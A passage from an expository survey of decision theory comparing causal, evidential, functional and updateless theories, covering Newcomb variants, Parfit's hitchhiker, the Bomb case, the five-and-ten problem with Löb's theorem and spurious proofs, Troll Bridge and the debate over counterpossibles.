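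Lu doubts that Death could have such selective foresight. If Death simulates her reasoning, the simulation will also end in a tie, so it won't show which way she will go. But a more detailed simulation could include whatever in her brain breaks the tie and still fail to predict a truly random coin toss.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The kicker has a gadget that makes the direction of the kick random but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the run-up for clues, the kicker should use the gadget. If the goalkeeper instead picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar the kicker without helping him. This states the causalist view clearly, but it won't persuade anyone who isn't already a causalist, because in the second case kickers who don't use the gadget score only 1% of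 the time, while those who use it should score about half the time.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, and gives a second case without a coin. Travel to Aleppo is now free, but the agent can also pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth 1,501 to her. So climbing is worth 500 if Death is on Olympus and −1 if he isn't. Wherever he is, she would do better in either city, so every standard version of CDT rejects the climb. EDT and FDT recommend it, since she expects to get 500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. But anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted this kind of result, so the case is unlikely to change their minds.

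A coin also doesn't help an agent who doesn't have one. Armendt warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it, and mentions a version in which Death will hunt down anyone who randomises. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, agrees. If CDT gives bad advice to people without coins, we can't defend it by pointing out that it would give them better advice if they had coins.

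### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if he believes she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce the payment, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will pay. Suppose being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

When she arrives, paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. CDT therefore recommends keeping the money. So does EDT, because she is already certain she has been rescued, so paying can't be evidence of it. If she expects to reason this way in the city, the driver will probably see it and leave her in the desert. FDT recommends paying, because the driver's judgment depended on what her decision function returns.

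The three theories agree if she can choose a policy before the driver decides, and is sure to follow it. A policy of paying gives her a 99% chance of a ride that costs $1,000 and a 1% chance of being left behind, for an average loss of $10,990. The average loss from a policy of not paying is $990,000.

The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes works similarly. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if he predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and that he is 99% accurate. She may see a full box or an empty one, so she has four policies:

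| If the million is there | If it isn't | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $10,010 |

But once she has seen the million, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. Whether a theory recommends two-boxing depends on what she is choosing and when:

| What the agent ranks | EDT | CDT | FDT |
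|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, after she has seen the million | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Policies, after the forecast but before she looks | One box if full | Two boxes | One box if full |
| Policies, before the forecast | One box if full | One box if full | One box if full |

Changing the options from acts to policies is therefore enough to change EDT's advice, provided the agent hasn't looked yet. A causalist must also choose early enough to influence the forecast. Meacham points out that she can't do this if the predictor made his forecast before she was born.

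Policies can also save an evidentialist from losing money. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, EDT still recommends the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She can therefore expect to lose $7 over the ten games. If she could choose a policy before hearing any predictions, EDT would recommend always betting on the Yankees, and she could expect to win $7, the same as a causalist.

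### Plans and binding

A policy helps the hitchhiker only if she follows it in the city. One way to ensure this is *binding*, or irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows she will face the boxes should bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast, if she can. But he denies that this makes one-boxing a rational decision. Binding turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

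Binding is useful even without predictors. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and the philosopher John Hawthorne imagined Satan offering Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, and so on, all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory, and that Eve's trouble is that she cannot bind herself.

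Meacham rejects this defence for the same reason he rejects the one based on coins: an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem. The defence would be a fair excuse if no theory could help an agent who can't bind herself, but some theories can.

In 1994 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent should choose among plans and carry out her plan for as long as she expects to do better by continuing than she would have done if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test once she is in the city, because losing $1,000 is better than being left in the desert. So she should pay, although keeping the money would be better. But if an agent makes a threat and it fails, she shouldn't carry it out if doing so would harm her, because she would have been better off never making it.

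Meacham gives a theory that doesn't require her to have made a plan. His *cohesive* decision theory evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. The value of a strategy S is

P₀(w₁ given S) × U(w₁) + … + P₀(wₙ given S) × U(wₙ),

where w₁, …, wₙ are the possible worlds and P₀ is her *initial* credence function. In the causal version, one images on S instead of conditioning. She then does whatever the best strategy says to do in her present situation, which is what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to.

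An agent's initial credences might be whatever she happened to believe first, but Meacham prefers the credences she ought to have with no evidence. A strategy can assign different acts to agents who have learned different things, so what she has learned since then affects which part of the strategy she carries out, but not how she ranks the strategies. Several people asked Meacham why an agent should rely on credences she no longer has. He replies that the complaint begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably means following standard decision theory, and that his theory is justified to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. That won't persuade anyone who finds it obvious that she should take both boxes once she has seen the million, since the evidential version of his theory tells her to take only one.

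### Updateless choice

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of it. An updateless agent keeps her original credences when she observes something. She uses them to work out which output of her decision procedure would be best, counting the effects wherever that procedure runs. Unlike Meacham's theory, Dai's treats the agent as a computation that may have several copies.

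At first, Dai's agent chose an output only for the observation she had actually made. Dai changed this in 2010 to handle cases where copies need to act differently. Suppose someone copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each copy $10 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. A copy that considers only her own number has no reason to prefer either letter. But if she chooses among policies, she can pick "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". The other copy will pick the same policy if both break ties the same way.

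Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that chooses policies in this kind of environment. An *infra-Bayesian* agent considers a set of hypotheses and ranks each policy by its expected reward under the worst of them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent picks a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy a reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The expected reward is then

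10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p),

which increases with p if a is above 0.55 and decreases if it is below. In simulations, the agent always took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

The programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no need to guard against a worst case. It takes one box because it ranks policies and knows that the predictor reads them. The experiment doesn't show how an agent could find out that it was in such an environment.

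Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach gives the best results in a version of Death in Damascus where one city is better than the other. With the figures used earlier, suppose Death reads the probability p with which the agent will go to Aleppo, and independently goes there with the same probability. Her policy is then worth 1,000 × 2p(1 − p) − p, which is highest, at about 499.5, when p is 0.49975. Her policy gives her what the merchant was selling, but only because this Death can't foresee how her own randomising will turn out.

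The best policy also depends on which problems the agent expects to face. Schwarz invents *Newcomb's Revenge*, in which a demon puts a million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but only people who would two-box in the original problem are likely to find the million. If both predictors are 99% accurate, people disposed to one-box in the original problem average $979,000 more there than people disposed to two-box, and $980,000 less in the Revenge. So the disposition to one-box is more profitable only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This is a good reason to be trustworthy, but it depends on facts about the world, not just on the theory of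 rational choice.

### Bomb

MacAskill's *Bomb* case, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is meant to show how badly FDT can go wrong. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion times, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again.

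CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if her decision function had returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent who is certain what state she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. One might reply that nobody should be completely certain of such things, but MacAskill answers that a similar principle would apply to an agent who was almost certain.

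Defenders of FDT can reply that we should judge the agent by her policy. If she values her life at V dollars, a policy of taking Left costs her V/10²⁴ on average, while taking Right costs her $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless V is more than 10²⁶. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* leads up to this conclusion from the less extreme case of a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing if you can. The article suggests making a general commitment now to cover all such cases.

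The calculation for Bomb assumes that the simulation read the same note. If it didn't, the agent could do even better with a policy of taking Left unless a note warns her about a bomb. The predictor would still almost always predict Left and leave out the bomb, and if it erred, the agent would lose $100 instead of her life. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw, but FDT's calculation requires it to have seen the note, because the formula links the prediction only to what the function returns for the agent's actual input.

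Even with that assumption, one can agree that Left is the better policy and deny that she should take it. MacAskill distinguishes between judging acts, dispositions and decision procedures. Some moral philosophers judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules, so they accept that a right act may have worse consequences than a wrong one. A defender of FDT could say something similar about rational acts, but would then have to stop arguing that FDT is right because its followers get more utility, or at least say whether acts, dispositions or decision procedures are supposed to get it.

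Schwarz makes a related point about an agent who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. She would have been better off if nobody had blackmailed her, but that "isn't on the table". Similarly, whatever she sees in the transparent boxes, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. An engineer designing an agent might still want it to refuse blackmail and leave the $1,000 behind, because the engineer can influence which situations it gets into. The agent in front of the bomb can no longer influence that. Anyone who defends taking Left has to explain why she should care about an average over cases she knows she isn't in.

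Gauthier's test allows her to pay the driver but not to take Left. If she planned to take Left and then found the bomb there, carrying out the plan would kill her, whereas without the plan she would have lost only $100, so she should give it up. But a predictor who knew she followed this test would foresee that she would give up the plan, so she would find the bomb and pay $100 almost every time.

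## Counterfactuals about a program whose output is fixed

The FDT agent facing the bomb works out what would follow if her decision function returned "Right", although it actually returns "Left". A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this supposition contradicts mathematics, much as "if 2 + 2 were 5" does. A counterfactual like this, whose "if" clause could not be true, is called a *counterpossible*.

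Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), much of the internet's encryption would fail. That would still seem true after someone had proved that P does not equal NP. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction (the *principle of explosion*), so it would also follow that the encryption would be fine. Logic alone therefore can't separate sensible counterpossibles from silly ones.

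A person who doesn't know what her decision function returns may never notice the contradiction, but it is harder to avoid for a program that can read its own code.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice that has no predictor and ought to be trivial. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own code and to the code of its surroundings. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it gets. The surroundings simply make U equal to A. The agent works like this:

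1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find nothing that favours it.

Part of the explanation is that "if" in these proofs is a *material conditional*, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the agent takes the $5, every statement that begins with "if A = 10" is true, including "if A = 10 then U = 0".

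This doesn't yet explain how the agent could prove such a statement before choosing. For that it needs *Löb's theorem*, from 1955. Suppose a system of arithmetic can prove that *if* some statement P is provable, then P is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then P". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, so it can prove P. By assumption, P is true if P is provable. So if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and P follows. The system can carry out all these steps itself.

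Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A long enough search will find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. U is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A is not 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two pieces of code, so the agent's system of arithmetic can prove step 5.
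7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The logic is correct and everything the agent has proved is true, but the agent treats a material conditional as if it described what would have happened. More thinking won't correct this mistake, and since the agent never takes the $10, it never sees evidence against its conclusion.

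The agent above is a little contrived, because it takes the $10 only by default. A fairer version would search for any proof of what taking each bill leads to, starting with the shortest proofs, and take whichever bill came out better. It would take the $10, since it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if we replace the agent's surroundings with a program that pays exactly the same amounts and is much harder to analyse, the shortest proof is spurious again.

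People can have equally odd beliefs about acts they won't perform. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. She still takes the $10, because her odd belief is about the worse option, whereas the program's is about the *better* one. Demski and Garrabrant's point is that people easily choose the larger bill, but nobody can yet write down how they do it. They aren't worried that future machines will fail to choose it.

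### Uncertainty and exploration

Uncertainty about its own behaviour does not reliably protect an agent from the spurious proof. Arguably, no real machine can be certain of what it will do, if only because its hardware might fail. A little uncertainty gives every act a credence above 0, so the agent can condition on any of them. But an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often still go through the proof on the assumption that it does.

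The conditional credences may also be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because a damaged agent would do many harmful things. If that is why it goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds that such an agent, conditioning on having chosen the best act, might pay a large sum to have itself reset.

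Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every act at random, so that it learns what each one leads to. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to experiment. Otherwise it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Taking an action at random can have different results from taking it as a policy. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard might have an interviewer who can read her source code. If she later stole something as a rare random experiment, the theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and might dismiss it as a one-off. But she wouldn't get the job if stealing were her normal policy, because the interviewer would see that in her code. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random experiments would therefore misjudge the results of stealing as a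 policy.

### Acting against the proof

Researchers who build agents out of proof searches usually block spurious proofs with the *chicken rule*, which makes the agent immediately perform any act it proves it won't perform.

Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. Suppose also that this first search covers slightly longer proofs than the main search. If the main search could find a proof of P, there would be a proof that U = 0 if A = 10. The code of the surroundings gives U = 10 if A = 10. Together these prove that A is not 10. The agent would find that proof in its first search and take the $10, which would make its conclusion false. So if arithmetic is consistent, the main search can't find a proof of P. The Löb argument now fails at step 2, because a proof of P would lead the agent to take the $10 instead of the $5.

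As long as arithmetic is consistent, an agent that follows the rule never has to defy a proof. *Troll Bridge* is designed to exploit what the agent believes about the case where arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses *and* arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case the agent gets −10. Nearly everyone thinks arithmetic is consistent, so the troll seems harmless and the agent should cross.

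Suppose the agent crosses if it proves that it won't cross (the chicken rule), or if it proves that crossing is worth 10. Otherwise it stays. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. It may have crossed because of the chicken rule. Then it found a proof that it doesn't cross.
3. It may instead have crossed because it found a proof that crossing is worth 10. Combined with the proof of Q, this again proves that it doesn't cross, since it can't get both 10 and −10.
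4. But running the agent's code proves that it does cross. Either way, arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent proves Q and stays where it is. It can't find a competing proof that crossing is worth 10, because that would require proving that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

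In effect, the agent concludes that it would cross only if its own logic were inconsistent, much as the other agent thought that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had hit it. This conclusion is hard to defend, because whether arithmetic is consistent doesn't depend on whether anyone crosses a bridge. The chicken rule stops the agent from proving what it will do, but it doesn't ensure that what the agent proves about its other options is useful. Agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of searching for proofs also fail on versions of the problem.

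### Two attempts at a definition

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define precisely the best act available to a given algorithm in given surroundings, not to find a program that anyone could run. They tried two ways of supposing that the algorithm returns something other than its actual output.

The first uses the kind of graph that FDT relies on, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. To draw it, one has to find every place where the surroundings run the same algorithm, even if someone has written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. One also has to account for imperfect copies. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should make the opponent's act depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness.

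Even with such a graph, one needs a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects the others. The effect is clear for an algorithm that explicitly copies the agent, but not for one that merely correlates with the agent or relies on a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for these cases.

Their second attempt doesn't use the graph. The surroundings are a program that contains the agent, so one can search for proofs about what that program returns if the agent takes a given act. The definition goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the acts and returns the first one for which one can prove in arithmetic that "if the agent does this, that outcome follows".

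For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, exploiting the other player is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. The program first searches for a proof that one of its actions yields 3. There is no such proof for cooperating, and none for defecting, because the other program would defect too. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and returns "cooperate". The programmer doesn't have to specify where the copy is, because any proof about the outcome has to take the copy into account.

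No computer could carry this out in general, because it would have to determine when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein consider that forgivable in a definition. They are more concerned that the definition needs proofs of definite outcomes, so it doesn't suit problems where the outcome depends partly on chance. Adapting it to expected utility would mean conditioning on an output that has probability 0, because the algorithm provably doesn't return it.

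It also gives wrong answers about simple programs. For example, a program might always return "Low" in an environment where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. We can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return "Medium", so by the principle of explosion we can also prove that if it returned "Medium", the outcome would be 3. If the search tries "Medium" before "High", it selects "Medium" as the best act. One might reply that such a program has no choices to evaluate, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* itself asks whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

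Surprisingly, the definition works when the agent it evaluates is the proof search itself. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the search won't return some act. By explosion, that act would then provably lead to the best outcome. The search must therefore return either that act, which contradicts the proof, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So the procedure has something like a chicken rule built in, and it gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. This success depends on the order of the search, and the procedure doesn't explain what would have happened under the other acts.

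Getting the best provable outcome isn't always enough, either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game in which a person and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets paid. The person knows the program can predict her, so she writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1. The program would probably have earned more if it had been worse at predicting.

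### Whose function is it?

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents who use FDT don't need counterpossibles. He distinguishes two readings of "my decision function". Suppose my raffle ticket has the number 7 on it. "If the number on my ticket were even" needn't mean "if 7 were even", because I might have had a different ticket. Similarly, "if my decision function returned 'one box'" can mean "if I had a function that returns 'one box'", which is possible.

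According to Kocurek, this reading still has the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and stay in Damascus. It also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes how they decide. The impossibility arises again only for an agent who is certain that she would still have the same function if its output were different. A person might reach that certainty after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming completely convinced of one decision theory. It is a more natural assumption for an artificial agent that has read its own source code, which is the kind of agent FDT's designers had in mind.

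This reading seems weakest in problems where the agent has a twin, because it allows the twin to stay the same. Schwarz's suggestion that an agent suppose herself to be a different kind of agent also allows this. None of the three problems on Kocurek's list involves a twin.

Kocurek thinks FDT can also handle cases where the impossibility is unavoidable. He responds to Schwarz's worry that supposing a contradiction breaks the rules of probability. If an agent supposes "A and not A" with probability 1, then A and "not A" must each have probability 1, but their probabilities are supposed to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" is ambiguous here. Theorists use their own "not" to state the rules of probability, but they should describe what the agent supposes using the agent's "not", which may work differently. Some logicians, for example, aren't certain of every statement of the form "A or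 not A", and a theorist can describe their credences without breaking any rules. If the two kinds of "not" have separate symbols, the contradiction appears only in the agent's language.

In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak develop a view of what counterpossibles mean. People readily accept that if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets in the solar system. They are imagining a change in what counts as a planet, not in Pluto. Kocurek and Jerzak extend this reading to logical words. To evaluate a counterpossible, one finds an interpretation that makes the "if" clause true and checks whether the rest is also true under that interpretation.

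That makes counterpossibles less mysterious, but an agent must still decide which interpretations to consider. Kocurek says that which ones are reasonable depends on the context, and that the problem "in a sense" lingers. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which ways of supposing work best in typical situations. They would then face the same difficulty as with random experiments, because an agent learns little about acts it never performs in the ordinary way.

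### No counterfactuals, or different code

The researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed two ways to avoid impossible suppositions. Her example is a robot that learns that its source code is A, takes act X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Code A returns X, so a world in which A returns Y is incoherent.

Taylor's first answer is that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, and while it is uncertain it can use material conditionals to work out what each act would guarantee and choose the act with the best guarantee. Once it knows that it takes X, every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is trivially true and no longer useful.

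This explains why the robot can deliberate without assuming anything impossible. But it makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the robot chose well, because an observer who has already run the code has no useful conditionals about Y. It also leaves the robot vulnerable to spurious proofs, which arise when an agent becomes sure of its act too early.

Taylor came to prefer her second answer, that the code depends on the *policy*. If the robot's policy had been to take Y on learning that its code was A, its code would have been something else, B, and the robot would have learned that instead. The supposed world is then coherent. A proof that code A returns X doesn't make taking Y look terrible, because a robot that took Y would have had different code. The drawback is that what the robot sees now depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later.

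Demski objected that the likeliest world in which the robot has different code may be nothing like the real one. Suppose the robot faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, with $10 always on the left and $5 on the right. It has to imagine a version of itself that has seen all this and still goes right. Perhaps programs like that mostly exist in worlds where going right pays $100. Demski suspected that the robot might then keep going right, say one time in ten, to imitate a program in a better world. He admitted that he was arguing loosely. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program which always maximises its payoff takes the smaller bill. Taylor seems right about which world is stranger, but that doesn't show that the coherent world is a better guide to what the robot should do.

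One could keep the changes small by supposing that the code is exactly like A except for an instruction to return Y in this one situation. The agent can then look for proofs about copies of itself with the choice written in. In the five-and-ten problem, such proofs are trivial to find, and the agent takes the $10. But this is close to CDT's intervention on the act, and has similar results. For example, another player might cooperate only with programs that cooperate *because* that player does. If the agent evaluates copies of itself that cooperate or defect no matter what, it will find that this player defects against both, so the agent will defect too.

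### Erasing what one knows

Chris Leong also wants suppositions that contain no contradictions, but gets them by removing information. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* begins with *raw counterfactuals*, which are complete and consistent ways things could have been. If several fit what the agent knows, it can compare them and pick the best, but if only one fits, there is strictly no decision to make. In that case, Leong erases some of the information until several consistent situations fit what is left.

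In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, only an agent that takes one box can see the million. So Leong erases the fact that the million is there. That leaves an agent that sees the million and takes one box, getting $1,000,000, and an agent that sees an empty box and takes both, getting $1,000. The first does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. The agent can't construct a spurious proof, because it no longer knows the facts about its own code that the proof requires. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten those facts.

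Sometimes the agent needs to remember more. Suppose that after taking one box it will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both it will choose between nothing and $10 million. If it forgets that it maximises its payoff, it can't tell what one-boxing leads to, since some one-boxers would then take the $1,000 instead of the $2,000. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* recommends comparing policies that cover all the choices at once. The best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million.

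Leong gives examples of what to erase but no general rule, and one commenter complained that there are too many ways to forget for this to count as a solution. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, an agent that sees the million can take one box or both without contradiction. Nothing then needs erasing, and the agent does better by taking both, for $1,001,000. So unless there is some other reason to erase what the agent sees, the advice changes as soon as the predictor is slightly fallible.

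The same commenter objected that a problem isn't trivial just because only one act fits the facts. Suppose a perfect predictor cooks you only meals it knows you will eat. If it serves you a pudding you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. But you should be someone who would refuse it, since then you would never have been served it. Leong answers that you can't literally be in a situation that your own choice makes impossible, but a program can have a response to an *input* that represents that situation. The predictor can then take account of that response even if the situation never occurs.

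### Forgetting what depends on the choice

*Operationalizing FDT* gives a more definite rule about what to forget. It starts with a graph in which some nodes are logical facts, such as whether the agent's algorithm pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The hitchhiker is already in town, which depends on whether her algorithm pays.

In CDT, an act's effects lie in the future, so the agent can't have observed them yet. An FDT agent, however, can observe things that depend on its output, so when it sets that output, it must decide whether to keep those observations. It must also decide whether to cut the links into the output node.

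| | Keep observed facts downstream | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming links | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Keep the incoming links | Doesn't pay (ordinary EDT) | Pays |

A hitchhiker who forgets that she is in town compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing. She pays because she has forgotten, whether or not she cuts the incoming links.

In other cases, cutting the incoming links changes what you do. Suppose you prove early in life that exactly one of two things is true: you will die soon, or you will burn $10. Burning the money doesn't affect your health. If you keep the incoming links, burning the $10 implies that you won't die soon, so you burn it. If you cut them, you keep the money. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open which rule is better, and expresses doubt that anyone could get such a proof.

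The rule works only if the graph is right. The post proposes finding the arrows between logical facts the way statisticians find causal arrows, by checking which facts are independent of each other given others. But an agent that already knows the facts gives them all credences of 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to check. The agent might go back to an earlier state in which it didn't know them, or it might treat two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share parts. One reader pointed out that comparing proofs can capture only positive dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

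The post's method is to draw the graph by intuition, test it against these independence rules, and revise it. The post acknowledges that a proper formalisation would have to do without the intuitive first step. Finding the arrows therefore remains largely the open problem that Yudkowsky and Soares left, though the rules give some idea of how to test a guess.

The post also shows that CDT can depend on impossible suppositions. Someone runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent, and each copy can press a button. If at least two copies press, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one does, it loses $1. A CDT agent that expects the other copies not to press won't press either, because it would lose $1. But identical deterministic copies can't act differently, so it is logically impossible for exactly one to press. An FDT agent considers what happens if all three press, which may also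 be impossible if their code determines that they don't. The post presents FDT's supposition as more reasonable in this case, but offers only an intuition for this.

### Explaining counterfactuals without using them

Leong later came to see consistent counterfactuals as one useful model among several, and argued that people construct counterfactuals for their own purposes instead of finding them in the world. This led Leong to claim more generally that one can explain counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. In *$1000 USD prize*, Leong offered that sum for the best post about the idea.

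The argument is that every explanation of counterfactuals seems to rely on counterfactuals. If someone says that we imagine alternatives because doing so helps us choose well, they are comparing how well we choose with how well we would choose if we didn't imagine them. Even a bare rule for manipulating symbols, such as "given this string, write that one", has to cover strings that nobody ever supplies. Leong doesn't think this makes counterfactuals illegitimate, because all justification of our beliefs may ultimately be circular.

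Some readers thought the problem was already solved, because a machine can follow Pearl's exact method for changing a model and calculating the result without first understanding "would". Leong replied that a description can leave out the word and still depend on the idea. Another reader saw nothing special about counterfactuals, because any attempt to justify a way of reasoning eventually relies on it, and people stop when the result is good enough for their purpose.

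A third response treated counterfactual reasoning as a set of things that brains do with their models of the world. On this view, someone who chooses badly in Newcomb's problem has made a mistake with a complicated psychological history, like a program that mistakes a picture of a dog for a cat. There needn't be a deeper, correct kind of counterfactual the person failed to grasp. Leong accepted that counterfactual reasoning evolved, but still wanted to know which ways of doing it we *should* use.

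Taylor argued from scientific practice that the ability to choose is more basic than physics. Two theories disagree only if they differ on some possible observation, and testing them means choosing which observation to make. Leong thought the argument showed only that counterfactuals are basic, because a determinist can say what an experiment would have revealed without claiming that anyone could have run it.

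If Leong is right about the circularity, it affects how we justify counterfactual reasoning more than how we do it. A program can calculate what its model implies about taking the $10 without first explaining what "would" means. But Pearl's method gives different results depending on whether the program sets its act or its algorithm's output, and we can give a circular justification for either choice.
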